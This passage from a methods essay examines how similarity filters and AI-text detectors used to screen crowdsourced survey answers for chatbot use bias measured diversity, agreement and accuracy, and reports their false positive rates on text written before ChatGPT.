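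These percentages are much higher than a real filter's false positive rate would be, because Yang and colleagues allowed a large distance between matching answers. At that distance, a second group of people, as large as the first, matched almost 90% of the first group's answers. But the pattern of whose answers get matched carries over to a real filter. The models matched typical human answers much more readily than unusual ones. In an example about uses for a rope, a person and a model both wrote "Lasso cattle", while the human suggestion to wear it as a belt had no match. In the fan fiction, passages near a model's output more often had familiar characters, settings and dialogue, while those without a match more often brought in characters from outside the Harry Potter world or used fragmentary prose.

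With a longer list of reference answers, the filter is therefore most likely to wrongly remove people who give conventional answers. A researcher can compensate by raising the similarity threshold as the list grows, but the filter will then miss more AI text that workers have reworded.

### Effects on diversity, agreement and accuracy

If the model's answer is also the most popular human one, deleting it makes people look more varied than they are. Suppose 40% of people give the model's answer to an open question and the rest divide evenly among six others, at 10% each. The chance that two random people agree is 0.4² + 6 × 0.1², or 22%. Even if none of these people used AI, the filter from the first example cuts the popular answer to 21.4% and raises the others to about 13% each. The chance of agreement then falls to 15%. A study of whether models are less diverse than people would therefore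 overstate the difference.

The effect can also go the other way. If there are only two possible answers and 40% of people give the model's answer, two random people agree 52% of the time. After the same filter they agree 66% of the time, because it has removed part of the minority. Whether a similarity filter inflates diversity therefore depends on whether the model gives the majority answer. Low agreement among the remaining annotators doesn't necessarily mean that the task was subjective, since the filter may have removed many of those who agreed.

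The filter lowers measured human accuracy when the model is right and raises it when the model is wrong. Suppose 70% of unaided people answer a factual question correctly, the model does too, and the filter removes 20% of the answers that match the model's. Measured human accuracy falls to 65.1%, and the model's lead grows. If the model instead makes the same mistake as the other 30%, the filter removes 20% of the wrong answers, and measured accuracy rises to 74.5%. A good model will be right more often than wrong over a whole test, so the filter will tend to make people look worse. This can also happen with multiple-choice labels when a researcher drops workers for matching the model.

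### Incorporation bias and circular analysis

Medical researchers have known a version of this error for decades. To evaluate a diagnostic test, they compare its results with a reference standard, the best available way of deciding who has the disease. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed why many tests had proved worthless after early enthusiasm. They warned that a test may look better than it is unless researchers keep its interpretation and the diagnosis independent of each other. Researchers now usually call this error incorporation bias, because the reference standard incorporates the test.

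Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe a study of how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicts major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin T. Using the test result to help define the outcome in this way inflates both sensitivity (the share of sick people the test finds) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears).

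If researchers use similarity to a model's outputs to decide who used AI, and then test on the filtered data how well similarity separates people from the model, they will overestimate its accuracy. In the example with the normal distribution, a cut-off of 0.75 wrongly flags 10.6% of honest people. On the filtered data it flags none of them, because the filter has already removed everyone above 0.75. Part of this error will carry over if anyone later uses those data as certified human text to test a new detector.

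A looser form of the bias occurs when experts make the diagnosis. In one study that Kohn and colleagues discuss, two cardiologists decided which patients had heart failure after reading charts that included the chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was then found to be the best clinical predictor of heart failure. As Kohn and colleagues point out, this shows only that heart size weighed heavily in the cardiologists' judgement. Similarly, researchers who pick out AI-written answers by their tidy structure can't then report that structure as a discovery about AI-written answers.

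A standard can avoid this overlap and still be poor. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review about dental X-rays, distinguishes between a standard's independence, its accuracy, and whether it captures the condition the study claims to detect. For example, a record of pasting is independent of what an answer says, but it isn't accurate as a sign of AI use if many honest people draft their answers in a word processor and paste them in.

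Neuroscience has a closer parallel for the effect on the baseline. A brain scanner records activity in up to about 100,000 small cubes called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to something and then measure how strongly those voxels respond. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls using the same data for both steps "double dipping". This distorts the results unless the measured quantity is independent of the selection rule when there is no real effect.

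To show how badly this can go wrong, they applied a common analysis to random numbers. They used all the data to select voxels whose activity appeared to differ between experimental conditions. They then split the data in half, trained a classifier on one half to tell the conditions apart and tested it on the other. Splitting the data didn't prevent bias, because the test half had already been used to choose the voxels. The classifier was right over 90% of the time on pure noise. When they selected the voxels with separate data, its accuracy dropped to the 50% expected from guessing.

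Selection can bias a result even when the quantity used for selection differs from the one being measured. In a second simulation, a brain region was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then tested whether they responded more to A than to B. A correct test would have found a false difference in about 5 of 100 runs, but theirs did so in 20. A similarity filter used in a study of opinions has the same structure, because it selects on wording and the study measures opinions, which are related to wording.

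Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis, and another 20 may have. Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't conclude that all these papers were wrong, because the distortions may often have been small and a paper's main claim might not depend on the affected result. But they noted that the distortion tends to make results fit the selection rule, which often reflects the hypothesis, and they called circularity "the error that beautifies results". Similarly, when a researcher expects people to differ from models, a similarity filter shifts the results toward that expectation.

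The same error can occur outside brain-scan studies. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes circular analysis in general terms and includes the removal of "outliers" by a retrospective rule that is related to the outcome. A similarity filter is also one-sided, because it deletes human answers that are too close to the model's but can't sensibly be applied to the model's own reference answers, which match themselves perfectly. Even if people and the model gave each answer equally often, filtering only the people's answers would create a difference.

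*Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis* (2022) warns against excluding data separately within each condition, because it produces too many false findings. A commentary, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination* (2023), defends the practice when applying one rule to all conditions would make selection bias worse, and says that the choice must depend on how the data came about. That seems right for AI use, since only the supposedly human annotations can come from the wrong source. Filtering only those annotations is reasonable if the rule flags the AI-written ones, but a similarity rule also flags many that people wrote.

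The usual remedy in brain imaging, selecting with one set of data and measuring with another, works less well here. Much of the bias in imaging comes from noise. A voxel gets selected partly because it happened to be high in one recording, and the same noise won't recur in a fresh one. A researcher could similarly flag people on one question and measure them on another, but someone who writes like a model on the first question probably does so on the second as well. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), Thomas Nichols notes that two halves of one person's data aren't independent at the group level, because both reflect that person's lasting characteristics. Using a separate question therefore removes the accidental part of the bias but leaves the part due to stable habits of thought and writing.

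### When the bias is negligible

A filter that deletes 2% of the answers can't move any percentage in the results by more than two points. This follows from the identity, since the averages of the kept and deleted answers can differ by at most 100 points. The researcher can calculate this limit without knowing who wrote the answers. With 100 participants, a percentage near 40% has a standard error of about five points, so a two-point shift hardly matters. It would matter in a sample of 10,000, and a small shift in percentage points would also matter for an answer that only 2% of people gave before filtering.

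The deletions in *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) can safely be ignored. The researchers asked 100 people on Prolific and ten models to describe an alien creature, then scored each creature by how many of ten features departed from Earth animals. They excluded and replaced three participants, two of them because their answers contained markdown, a formatting code common in chatbot output. Even if all three creatures had scored 10 and their replacements 0, the human average would have changed by only 0.3 points. Markdown also probably has little to do with how strange a person's alien is.

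The bias is also small when copied text is much more similar to model outputs than anything people write unaided, as may happen with long answers, because the threshold can then be high. In the example with the normal distribution, raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.90 reduces the share of honest people removed from 10.6% to 0.6%, and the shift in the mean from 0.0245 to 0.002. But the higher cut-off is only useful if most AI-written answers score above it, and workers who edit the chatbot's text may well score below it.

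A conclusion can survive a large bias that works against it. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) discusses a study of how well scans detect blocked or broken shunts, tubes that drain fluid from the brain, in children. The reference standard was the surgeon's decision to operate, and the surgeons had seen the scans, so the study probably overstated the scans' accuracy. It still found that their accuracy was rather poor. The bias could only have raised the measured accuracy, so the true accuracy was probably worse, and the conclusion held.

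If a researcher removes the people whose answers are most like the model's and the rest still closely resemble the model, that is good evidence of resemblance, as long as few AI-written answers got past the filter. Filtering doesn't strengthen a finding that people and models differ, because it biases the result toward a difference.

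## Similarity filters tested on answers from before ChatGPT

Researchers can't count a similarity filter's false positives in recent data, because they don't know who worked unaided. Older data avoid this problem, since hardly anyone answered surveys with a language model before ChatGPT came out. A filter that flags an answer from 2021 is almost certainly wrong, so the share of old answers it flags is its false positive rate.

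Text from before ChatGPT could still have come from GPT-3, which was released in 2020. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using scientific peer reviews from 2017 or earlier as its human texts. The Pew Research Center reasoned similarly in 2026 when it estimated how many web pages AI had written. One of its two detectors flagged about 1% of the pages collected before ChatGPT, and Pew warned that the flagged pages probably included human text.

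Answers from before ChatGPT can only reveal a filter's false positives. To find out how many AI-written answers the filter misses, researchers need texts they know a model wrote.

### Seven surveys from 2021 to 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested the similarity filter on open-ended answers from seven surveys. Of the four from 2021, one was about smart-home devices, one was about crowdsourcing, and two were about software (one of app users, the other of non-users). The other three, from July 2023 to June 2024, were about energy, software and cyberbullying by AI systems.

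An answer's score was its highest cosine similarity to the 20 reference answers for its question. The test excluded the smart-home survey because its answers came from an interactive format. This left 643 old and 1,884 new answers. The table shows the share of answers above each threshold under the "basic prompt", which gave the models only the survey question.

| Survey | Participants from | Answers | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
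|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App users, June 2021 | Reddit, Craigslist | 170 | 15.88% | 8.82% | 1.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Non-users, June 2021 | Reddit, Craigslist | 313 | 7.35% | 4.47% | 1.92% | 0.64% | 0.32% |
| Crowdsourcing, September 2021 | Mechanical Turk | 160 | 13.12% | 6.25% | 1.25% | 0% | 0% |
| All old answers | | 643 | 11.04% | 6.07% | 1.56% | 0.31% | 0.16% |
| Energy, July 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 1,166 | 6.09% | 3.00% | 2.23% | 1.89% | 1.29% |
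| Software, March 2024 | Prolific | 198 | 14.65% | 7.58% | 2.53% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyberbullying, June 2024 | Mechanical Turk | 520 | 15.74% | 14.59% | 13.82% | 11.32% | 4.80% |
| All new answers | | 1,884 | 9.66% | 6.68% | 5.46% | 4.30% | 2.12% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the filter flags more of the 2021 answers than of the 2024 answers, and it would remove the answers of one in nine people who didn't use AI. AI use can't have been more common in 2021 than in 2024, so at this threshold the filter mostly picks up how closely unaided people's answers to a given question resemble a model's.

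The reversal is partly an effect of weighting. The energy survey supplies 62% of the new answers and has the lowest rate at the 0.7 threshold. Its answers average 14 words, compared with about 30 in the old surveys, and a short answer probably covers too little of a long reference answer to score highly. (Short answers match by chance more easily when the references are just as short, as with one-line metaphors.) If every survey counts equally, the rates are 12.1% for the old surveys and 12.2% for the new. So the filter can't distinguish the two periods at 0.7, and people's answers did not become less model-like after 2021.

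### What a stricter threshold gains and gives up

The old answers also give a rough idea of how many flags in the new surveys are mistakes. Suppose all 1,884 new answers came from unaided people, and the filter flagged them at the same rate as the old ones. The percentages are precise enough to work back to numbers of answers:

| Threshold | Old answers flagged | Flags expected among new answers if all were unaided | New answers flagged | Surplus |
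|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71 | 208 | 182 | −26 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 114 | 126 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 29 | 103 | 74 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 6 | 81 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 40 | 37 |

AI use might explain only the surplus. At 0.8, more than a quarter of the flagged answers could still be honest. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes most of the expected mistakes without reducing the surplus. Raising it to 0.9 spares about three more honest people but halves the surplus, which returns dozens of probably AI-written answers to the data. Nobody knows how many other AI-written answers scored below 0.8.

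In hindsight, 0.85 looks like the best of the five thresholds, but this is based on two old answers, and a threshold chosen for doing well on one dataset will usually do a little worse on the next. The rate at 0.9 comes from one answer out of 643, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%.

At a similarity threshold of 0.9, the filter flagged three old answers and 62 new ones when it used reference answers that the models wrote with different sentiments. It did better in this test with references from the basic prompt and a lower threshold of 0.85, flagging fewer old answers (two) and more new ones (81).

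### One survey behind the rise

The cyberbullying survey accounts for 72 of the 103 new answers above 0.8 and 25 of the 40 above 0.9. Without it, the share of new answers above 0.8 falls from 5.46% to 2.3%, which is close enough to the 1.56% for old answers that chance could explain the difference.

The cyberbullying survey does have an unusual number of very high scores. Of its 82 answers above 0.7, 59 are also above 0.85, compared with only two of 71 in the old surveys. This looks like a separate group of answers that are very close to the references, as pasted text would be. The pattern is better evidence of AI use than the averages are, because it appears within a single survey and doesn't depend on comparing different topics.

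It isn't proof, though, because an unaided person who agrees with the reference answer and repeats the question's wording will also score highly. One reference answer that Zhang and colleagues print, for example, agrees that internet users need protection from cyberbullying by AI and calls this just as important as protection from human bullies. No survey from 2021 asked this question, so we can't tell how often unaided people would have scored highly on it.

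In the energy survey, the rates level off at between 1% and 2%, which would fit a small number of people pasting answers. The Prolific survey on software shows no such group. Its rates fall from 14.65% at a threshold of 0.7 to zero at 0.85, almost exactly as they do for the app users in 2021.

The old and new samples also differ in recruitment. Three-quarters of the old answers came from people recruited through Reddit and Craigslist, while nine-tenths of the new ones came from Mechanical Turk. Only one old survey in the test used Mechanical Turk, and it has 160 answers. A difference between 2021 and 2024 could therefore reflect the platform or the topic as well as the arrival of ChatGPT. Repeating an old survey word for word with similar participants would remove most of this doubt.

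### Asking a model to judge

Zhang and colleagues' second method needs no reference answers. They showed each answer to a model and asked whether AI had written it. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 6.16% of the old answers, and it flagged 30.55% of the new ones. GPT-4, the more capable model, wrongly flagged 42.25% of the old answers. Both models are several generations old, and a current one might judge better.

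These averages count each survey equally, whereas the similarity averages count each answer equally. With answers counted equally, GPT-3.5 flagged 9.6% of the old answers and 38.9% of the new ones. Both figures are higher than the survey averages because the largest survey in each period also had the highest share of flagged answers.

Of the same 1,884 new answers, the similarity filter flags 2% at its strictest threshold, while GPT-3.5 flags 31% by the published average. If 30% of the answers really were AI-written, a threshold of 0.9 would catch about one in 15 of them, and a threshold of 0.8 about one in seven. The filter could be missing that many, since workers reword what they copy and a model can answer a question in many ways. But GPT-3.5 may also have flagged hundreds of people who wrote their own answers. Its false positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 13.9% across the old surveys,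 and the rate in a new survey on another topic could be higher.

The methods also rank the surveys differently by suspected AI use. GPT-3.5 flagged the highest share of answers in the energy survey, 48.7%, although only 1.3% of that survey's answers scored above 0.9. GPT-4 flagged the lowest share in the same survey, 32.1%, lower even than its rates for the surveys from 2021. If all these percentages measured AI use, they should rank the surveys in roughly the same order.

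The 2% figure is the share of answers that closely match one of 20 references, and the 31% figure is the share that GPT-3.5 flagged as suspicious, so neither estimates how many answers were AI-written. Zhang and colleagues treat the 31% as consistent with the roughly 30% that Veselovsky and colleagues reported, but that result came from other workers doing a different task, and the 31% is an average of rates ranging from 18% to 49%. Xu and Malkin, in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite the surveys as evidence that roughly 30% of open-ended answers were AI-generated, but don't mention the much lower result from the similarity filter.

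### Setting the threshold from old texts

Research on peer review, in which scientists assess one another's papers, has gone further by having models review papers that people reviewed before ChatGPT. Researchers then know which reviews of a paper are human and which are AI, so they can measure how often a filter flags human reviews and how often it misses AI ones.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested a similarity filter on reviews from two large AI conferences. The filter compared each review with models' reviews of the same paper. They chose the false positive rate they would accept, then raised the similarity threshold until the filter met that rate on human reviews from before ChatGPT at one conference. They then tested the threshold on other reviews from both.

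| Accepted false positive rate | Rate in the test | GPT-4o reviews caught | Gemini reviews caught | Claude reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 63.5% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.5–0.8% | 83.7% | 80.3% | 75.8% |
| 1% | 1.0–1.3% | 88.8% | 86.5% | 81.8% |

On new reviews, the false positive rates stayed close to the accepted rates. The table also shows that lowering the accepted rate from 1% to 0.1% spares nine more honest reviewers in every thousand from being wrongly flagged, but misses another 22 to 27 of every hundred AI reviews.

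Partial AI use is much harder to catch. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn a person's bullet points into full reviews, the filter caught only 18.6% of them at the 1% setting. The filter flagged 2.6% of the human reviews that a model had edited lightly, but 82.3% of those the model had rewritten as heavily as possible. A worker who supplies the opinion and lets a chatbot do the writing would often pass the filter.

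Saha and colleagues used 45 reference reviews per paper and trained a classifier on the 45 similarity scores. It caught about 98% of the fully AI-written reviews, but also flagged 4.0% of the human-written reviews and 8.2% of the human-written reviews that a model had polished. They concluded that similarity is too unreliable for judging individual reviews, while Yu and colleagues presented it as an improvement on existing detectors. Their results differ less than their conclusions, because a filter that catches nearly all AI text must produce more false positives than one that misses a tenth or more of it.

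These reviews are also easier to filter than most survey answers because they are much longer, about 350 words in Saha and colleagues' data. A filter for short answers will probably miss more AI text at the same false positive rate.

Survey researchers can borrow the procedure but not the numbers, because a similarity of 0.85 has no fixed meaning. Scores depend on the embedding program, the length of the texts and the number of reference answers. The 0.31% that Zhang and colleagues found at 0.85 therefore can't be used to estimate how many honest metaphors Cheng and colleagues deleted at the same value. To estimate that, researchers could take answers to the same question from before ChatGPT and score them with the same program and references.

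Showing that a filter has a low false positive rate takes many old answers. If it flags none of n honest answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. None of the 160 crowdsourcing answers scored above 0.85, which only shows that the rate is probably below 2%. To show that it's below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 old answers without a single flag. Even then, the few people flagged may not be typical of the rest.

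### Human language since 2022

A threshold set on answers from 2021 works today only if people still write as they did then. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested how quickly such a standard becomes outdated by pretending that language models had arrived in 2010. They gave detection methods human abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 and AI rewrites of them, then applied the methods to human abstracts from later years. A widely used method for estimating the share of AI text gave 2.3% for sentences from 2010 and 15.1% for sentences from 2020, although the true share was practically zero in both years. A sentence-level detector wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020.

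Both methods learn from human text, so changes in how people write harm them directly. A similarity filter uses no human text, so these changes affect it only if they make people's writing more or less similar to the model's. Both kinds of change seem to have happened since 2022.

Speech gives the clearest evidence that people's own language is moving towards that of models, because a written text may contain a model's words that its author never adopted. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched unscripted conversation in more than 800,000 podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT overuses. They compared each word's frequency with that of a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level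 between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overuses most, 28 became more frequent.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, but many people now talk to chatbots every day. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson and Galpin (2025) found a moderate rise in model-associated words in a smaller collection of podcasts, but left open whether models caused it.

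Some of the words have since become less common. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" began to decline in scientific abstracts in April 2024, soon after researchers had named it and similar words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", a more ordinary word that ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. They think authors were removing words that might reveal they had used ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at a conference on human-computer interaction, found that 11 of 17 typical AI words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at that level in 2026. Because some words fell sharply and others did not, the study argues instead that newer models had probably stopped producing the words that declined.

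Both may be true, but the podcasts suggest that at least some people avoid these words on purpose. By the end of Yakura and colleagues' study period, "delve" had fallen about 35% below its expected level in podcasts on all topics. That estimate is rough, but if models had merely stopped using the word, speakers should have gone back to using it about as often as before, not less. People can also keep up this kind of avoidance when they try. In an experiment in Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026), participants took turns editing a news article to make it sound more human, each starting from the previous person's version. They found things to change in every round, and the vocabulary became steadily less varied.

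The false positive rate could therefore have risen or fallen since 2021. Even if the average hasn't changed, the filter may now flag different people, with regular chatbot users more at risk when they write their own answers. Single words probably have little effect on similarity, because embeddings mostly reflect meaning, and "delve into" means much the same as "explore". The effect would be larger if people were adopting a model's arguments or the order it puts them in, which word counts can't detect.

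Recent texts can't settle the matter because they combine changes in how people write with text from models. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that when models rewrite people's texts, the content stays mostly the same but differences in writing complexity shrink by 21% to 50%. A collection of texts can therefore become more uniform even if nobody's own style has changed. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two commercial detectors flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% and 8.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the later authors surely used AI, and others may have written honestly and been wrongly flagged, but it is impossible to tell from the abstracts how many of each there were.

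Ren and colleagues know of no remedy except paying people to write new text under conditions that rule out AI. They add that this text will differ from other human writing because people write differently when paid. That is hardly a drawback for annotations, which people write for pay anyway.

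## AI-text detectors tested on text of known origin

An AI-text detector looks for general signs of machine writing, so unlike a similarity filter it needs no reference answers. Researchers can test both on human texts from before ChatGPT and on texts they had a model write. In such tests, the best commercial detectors wrongly flag almost no long human texts. Short survey answers are much harder to classify, and free detectors often do badly even on long texts.

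### How detectors work

One family of detectors scores how predictable a text is. A language model goes through it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and calculates how probable each token was, given the ones before it. The simplest score is the average of the logarithms:

s = [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens and p is the probability of each. Models mostly produce likely words, so a score near zero suggests AI and a very negative score suggests a human writer. Binoculars, a widely tested detector of this kind, compares how predictable the text is under two related models.

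The other family consists of classifiers trained on human and AI texts. Emi and Spero (2024) describe one such classifier, the commercial detector Pangram. They search for human texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written, have a model write a counterpart to each, and train the classifier again on both. Pangram's training therefore includes extra examples of human writing that resembles a model's, which is the human writing a similarity filter is most likely to delete.

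Both families still measure resemblance to models. Someone who puts common words in a common order will get a high predictability score, and a classifier flags whatever looks like the AI texts in its training data. But *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separated style from opinion and showed that the resemblance is more in style. Pangram 4 flagged 92% of the documents that models wrote from detailed outlines of human texts, but only 8% of the 50 stories that 17 computer scientists wrote from outlines of AI stories.

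Pangram will therefore usually not flag text by someone who shares the model's opinion but writes in their own way, so it is safer than a similarity filter in a study of opinions. It is less safe in a study of how people write. Predictability scores probably fall between Pangram and a similarity filter, since people tend to express common opinions in predictable words.

Rajendhran and colleagues also built a detector that judges the ideas in an outline of the text and ignores the wording. It flagged 68% of the stories that people wrote from AI plans, and on standard benchmarks it wrongly flagged an average of 0.6% of human documents. Using it to filter annotations would still create bias, though, because the human annotations it wrongly removed would be those whose ideas resemble a model's output.

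### Survey answers with a known author

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) introduces ASURRE, a benchmark built from three surveys that predate ChatGPT. It pairs the human answers with three kinds of AI answers. For the first, a model revised a person's own answers. For the second, it wrote answers from the question alone. For the third, it imitated a particular respondent through the whole survey, using a description of that person's style, mood and usual answer length, and could skip questions.

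They then ran six existing detectors and reported the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI respondent above a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the best of the six for each survey. For imitation, it averages the best results over four versions of the model's instructions.

| Survey | Revised answers | Fully generated answers | Imitated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
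| PhD students, 2019 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Researchers' use of social media, 2017 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Mental health in the tech industry, 2017–18 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

These figures are slightly optimistic, since a researcher wouldn't know in advance which detector would do best. One trained classifier, RADAR, had an AUROC of 0.25 for fully generated answers in the PhD survey, so it usually scored the person as more machine-like than the AI. Deleting the answers it rated highest would have removed mostly human answers. Asking a chatbot to judge the answers was no better than guessing. On the other hand, the benchmark includes no commercial detector, and the detectors had little text to work with, since the median respondent wrote 26, 9 and 45 words in the three surveys across all their answers.

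### Scoring the whole respondent

Single answers by an imitating model looked human, but its complete sets of answers did not. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each respondent on four cues:

- The length of the shortest answer. In the PhD survey the median was two words for people and six for the model.
- How much the answers vary in length, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The medians in the same survey were 0.67 and 0.33.
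- The average cosine similarity between each answer and its question, which was slightly higher for the model in two of the surveys.
- The number of questions answered. In the mental health survey, the median person answered two of the ten open questions and the model, when left to decide for itself, answered all ten.

The method also needs five respondents from the same survey who are known to be human. For each cue, it takes the median of these five and the typical distance from that median (the median absolute deviation). A new respondent's result on the cue is

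(their value − the median) / the typical distance

with the sign reversed where a low value suggests AI. The respondent's score is the largest of the four results. If the five people typically answered two questions, give or take one, someone who answered all ten would get (10 − 2)/1 = 8 on that cue, and so at least 8 overall.

For imitated respondents, this approach raised the mean AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 27.7% of the AI respondents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. On the social media survey, where most answers were only a few words long, it caught a smaller share than those detectors at the same false positive rate.

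The score doesn't depend on opinions, so filtering by it won't remove people simply for agreeing with a model. But some real people also write answers of even length, leave nothing blank and keep to the question. They are likely to be conscientious, interested in the topic or used to filling in forms. One high cue is enough for a high score, so someone who answers every question risks being removed even if their answers are irregular.

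In the mental health survey, this could bias the main results. Five of the ten questions asked about conversations on mental health with current and former employers and coworkers. Someone who had held all these conversations would have more to report than someone who had kept quiet, and would score higher. Excluding high scorers would then make such conversations look rarer than they are.

Wang and colleagues checked for one bias, a difference between native and non-native English speakers. In the PhD survey, the score flagged 0.6% of the non-native speakers and 2.4% of the native speakers, partly because the non-native speakers wrote shorter answers that kept less closely to the question. The social media survey showed a gap in the same direction. The mental health survey had only ten non-native speakers, too few to compare.

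Five respondents known to be human are enough to rank respondents, but finding the cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of people would take many more. The top of the ranking also contains few AI respondents when AI use is rare. If 5% of respondents used AI, they would make up only about three of the ten highest scorers. Wang and colleagues recommend using the score as a reason to look more closely at someone's answers, and advise against using it to exclude people or refuse to pay them.

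### Why short answers are harder

A predictability score is an average over tokens, and an average of few values varies more than an average of many. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a threshold set on long texts. Let the threshold give a false positive rate α at length n₀, and let z be the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the rate at length n is

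1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

If the rate is 5% at 200 tokens, z is 1.645, and the formula gives a rate of about 21% at 50 tokens. Janga and Zhan checked the formula on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. The table shows their results for Binoculars.

| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, threshold set at 200 tokens | AI texts caught, threshold set for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
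| 20 | 24.0% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Setting a separate threshold for each length returns the false positive rate to about 5%, but the detector then misses most short AI texts. The answers in the 2023 energy survey that Zhang and colleagues examined averaged 14 words, or roughly 20 tokens. At that length, Binoculars would catch about one in eight AI answers and wrongly flag one in 20 human-written ones. If a tenth of the workers used AI, most of the flagged answers would be human-written.

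The detector based on average log-probability fails differently on short texts. Short human texts are less predictable on average, probably because the model has little context, so the threshold set on 200-token texts flagged only 1.0% of ten-token human texts. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of ten-token human texts, the detector caught only 3.7% of the AI texts.

The kind of text also matters. With a single threshold for all 50-token texts, the same score flagged 13.2% of the encyclopedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. To set a reliable threshold, a researcher therefore needs old answers that are similar in length and respond to similar questions.

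Commercial detectors seem to perform better. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, reports error rates near zero for Pangram, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. According to The Decoder, Pangram's error rates in this study mostly stayed below 1% even for short texts, while its two commercial rivals did poorly on the shortest ones. The texts included restaurant and product reviews, which are closer to survey answers than scientific abstracts are, though few reviews are as short as a one-line answer.

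### Long texts and new models

The strongest evidence of a low false positive rate comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published in a leading scientific journal between 2009 and 2018, so the true rate for such texts is very probably below 0.11%.

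They also had 23 models reduce abstracts to key points and write them out again. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23. Pangram caught some other recent models easily, so newness alone doesn't explain the difference. In experiments with their own detectors, Nakajima and Mizuno found that detection dropped suddenly where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, although detection had been above 99% for the model just before it.

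One remedy is to train a detector for each model and flag any text that at least one of them flags. Each of the 23 detectors wrongly flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but together they flagged 11.9%. Adding reference answers to a similarity filter creates the same problem, because each one is another chance of a false match. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. It was lower because the detectors often flagged the same people's abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

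Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so these exact rates no longer describe the product on sale. Any replacement will face the same difficulty when the next unusual model comes out. Until its makers update it to detect that model's text, its low false positive rate will protect honest workers, but it may miss a lot of AI text.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar pattern with June 2026 versions. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long. A third commercial detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19 of them. All three caught nearly every AI passage written from a basic prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of those in which the model had imitated a particular author's style. Software for disguising AI text lowers detection much further. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer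 than 4% of AI rewrites disguised with such software.

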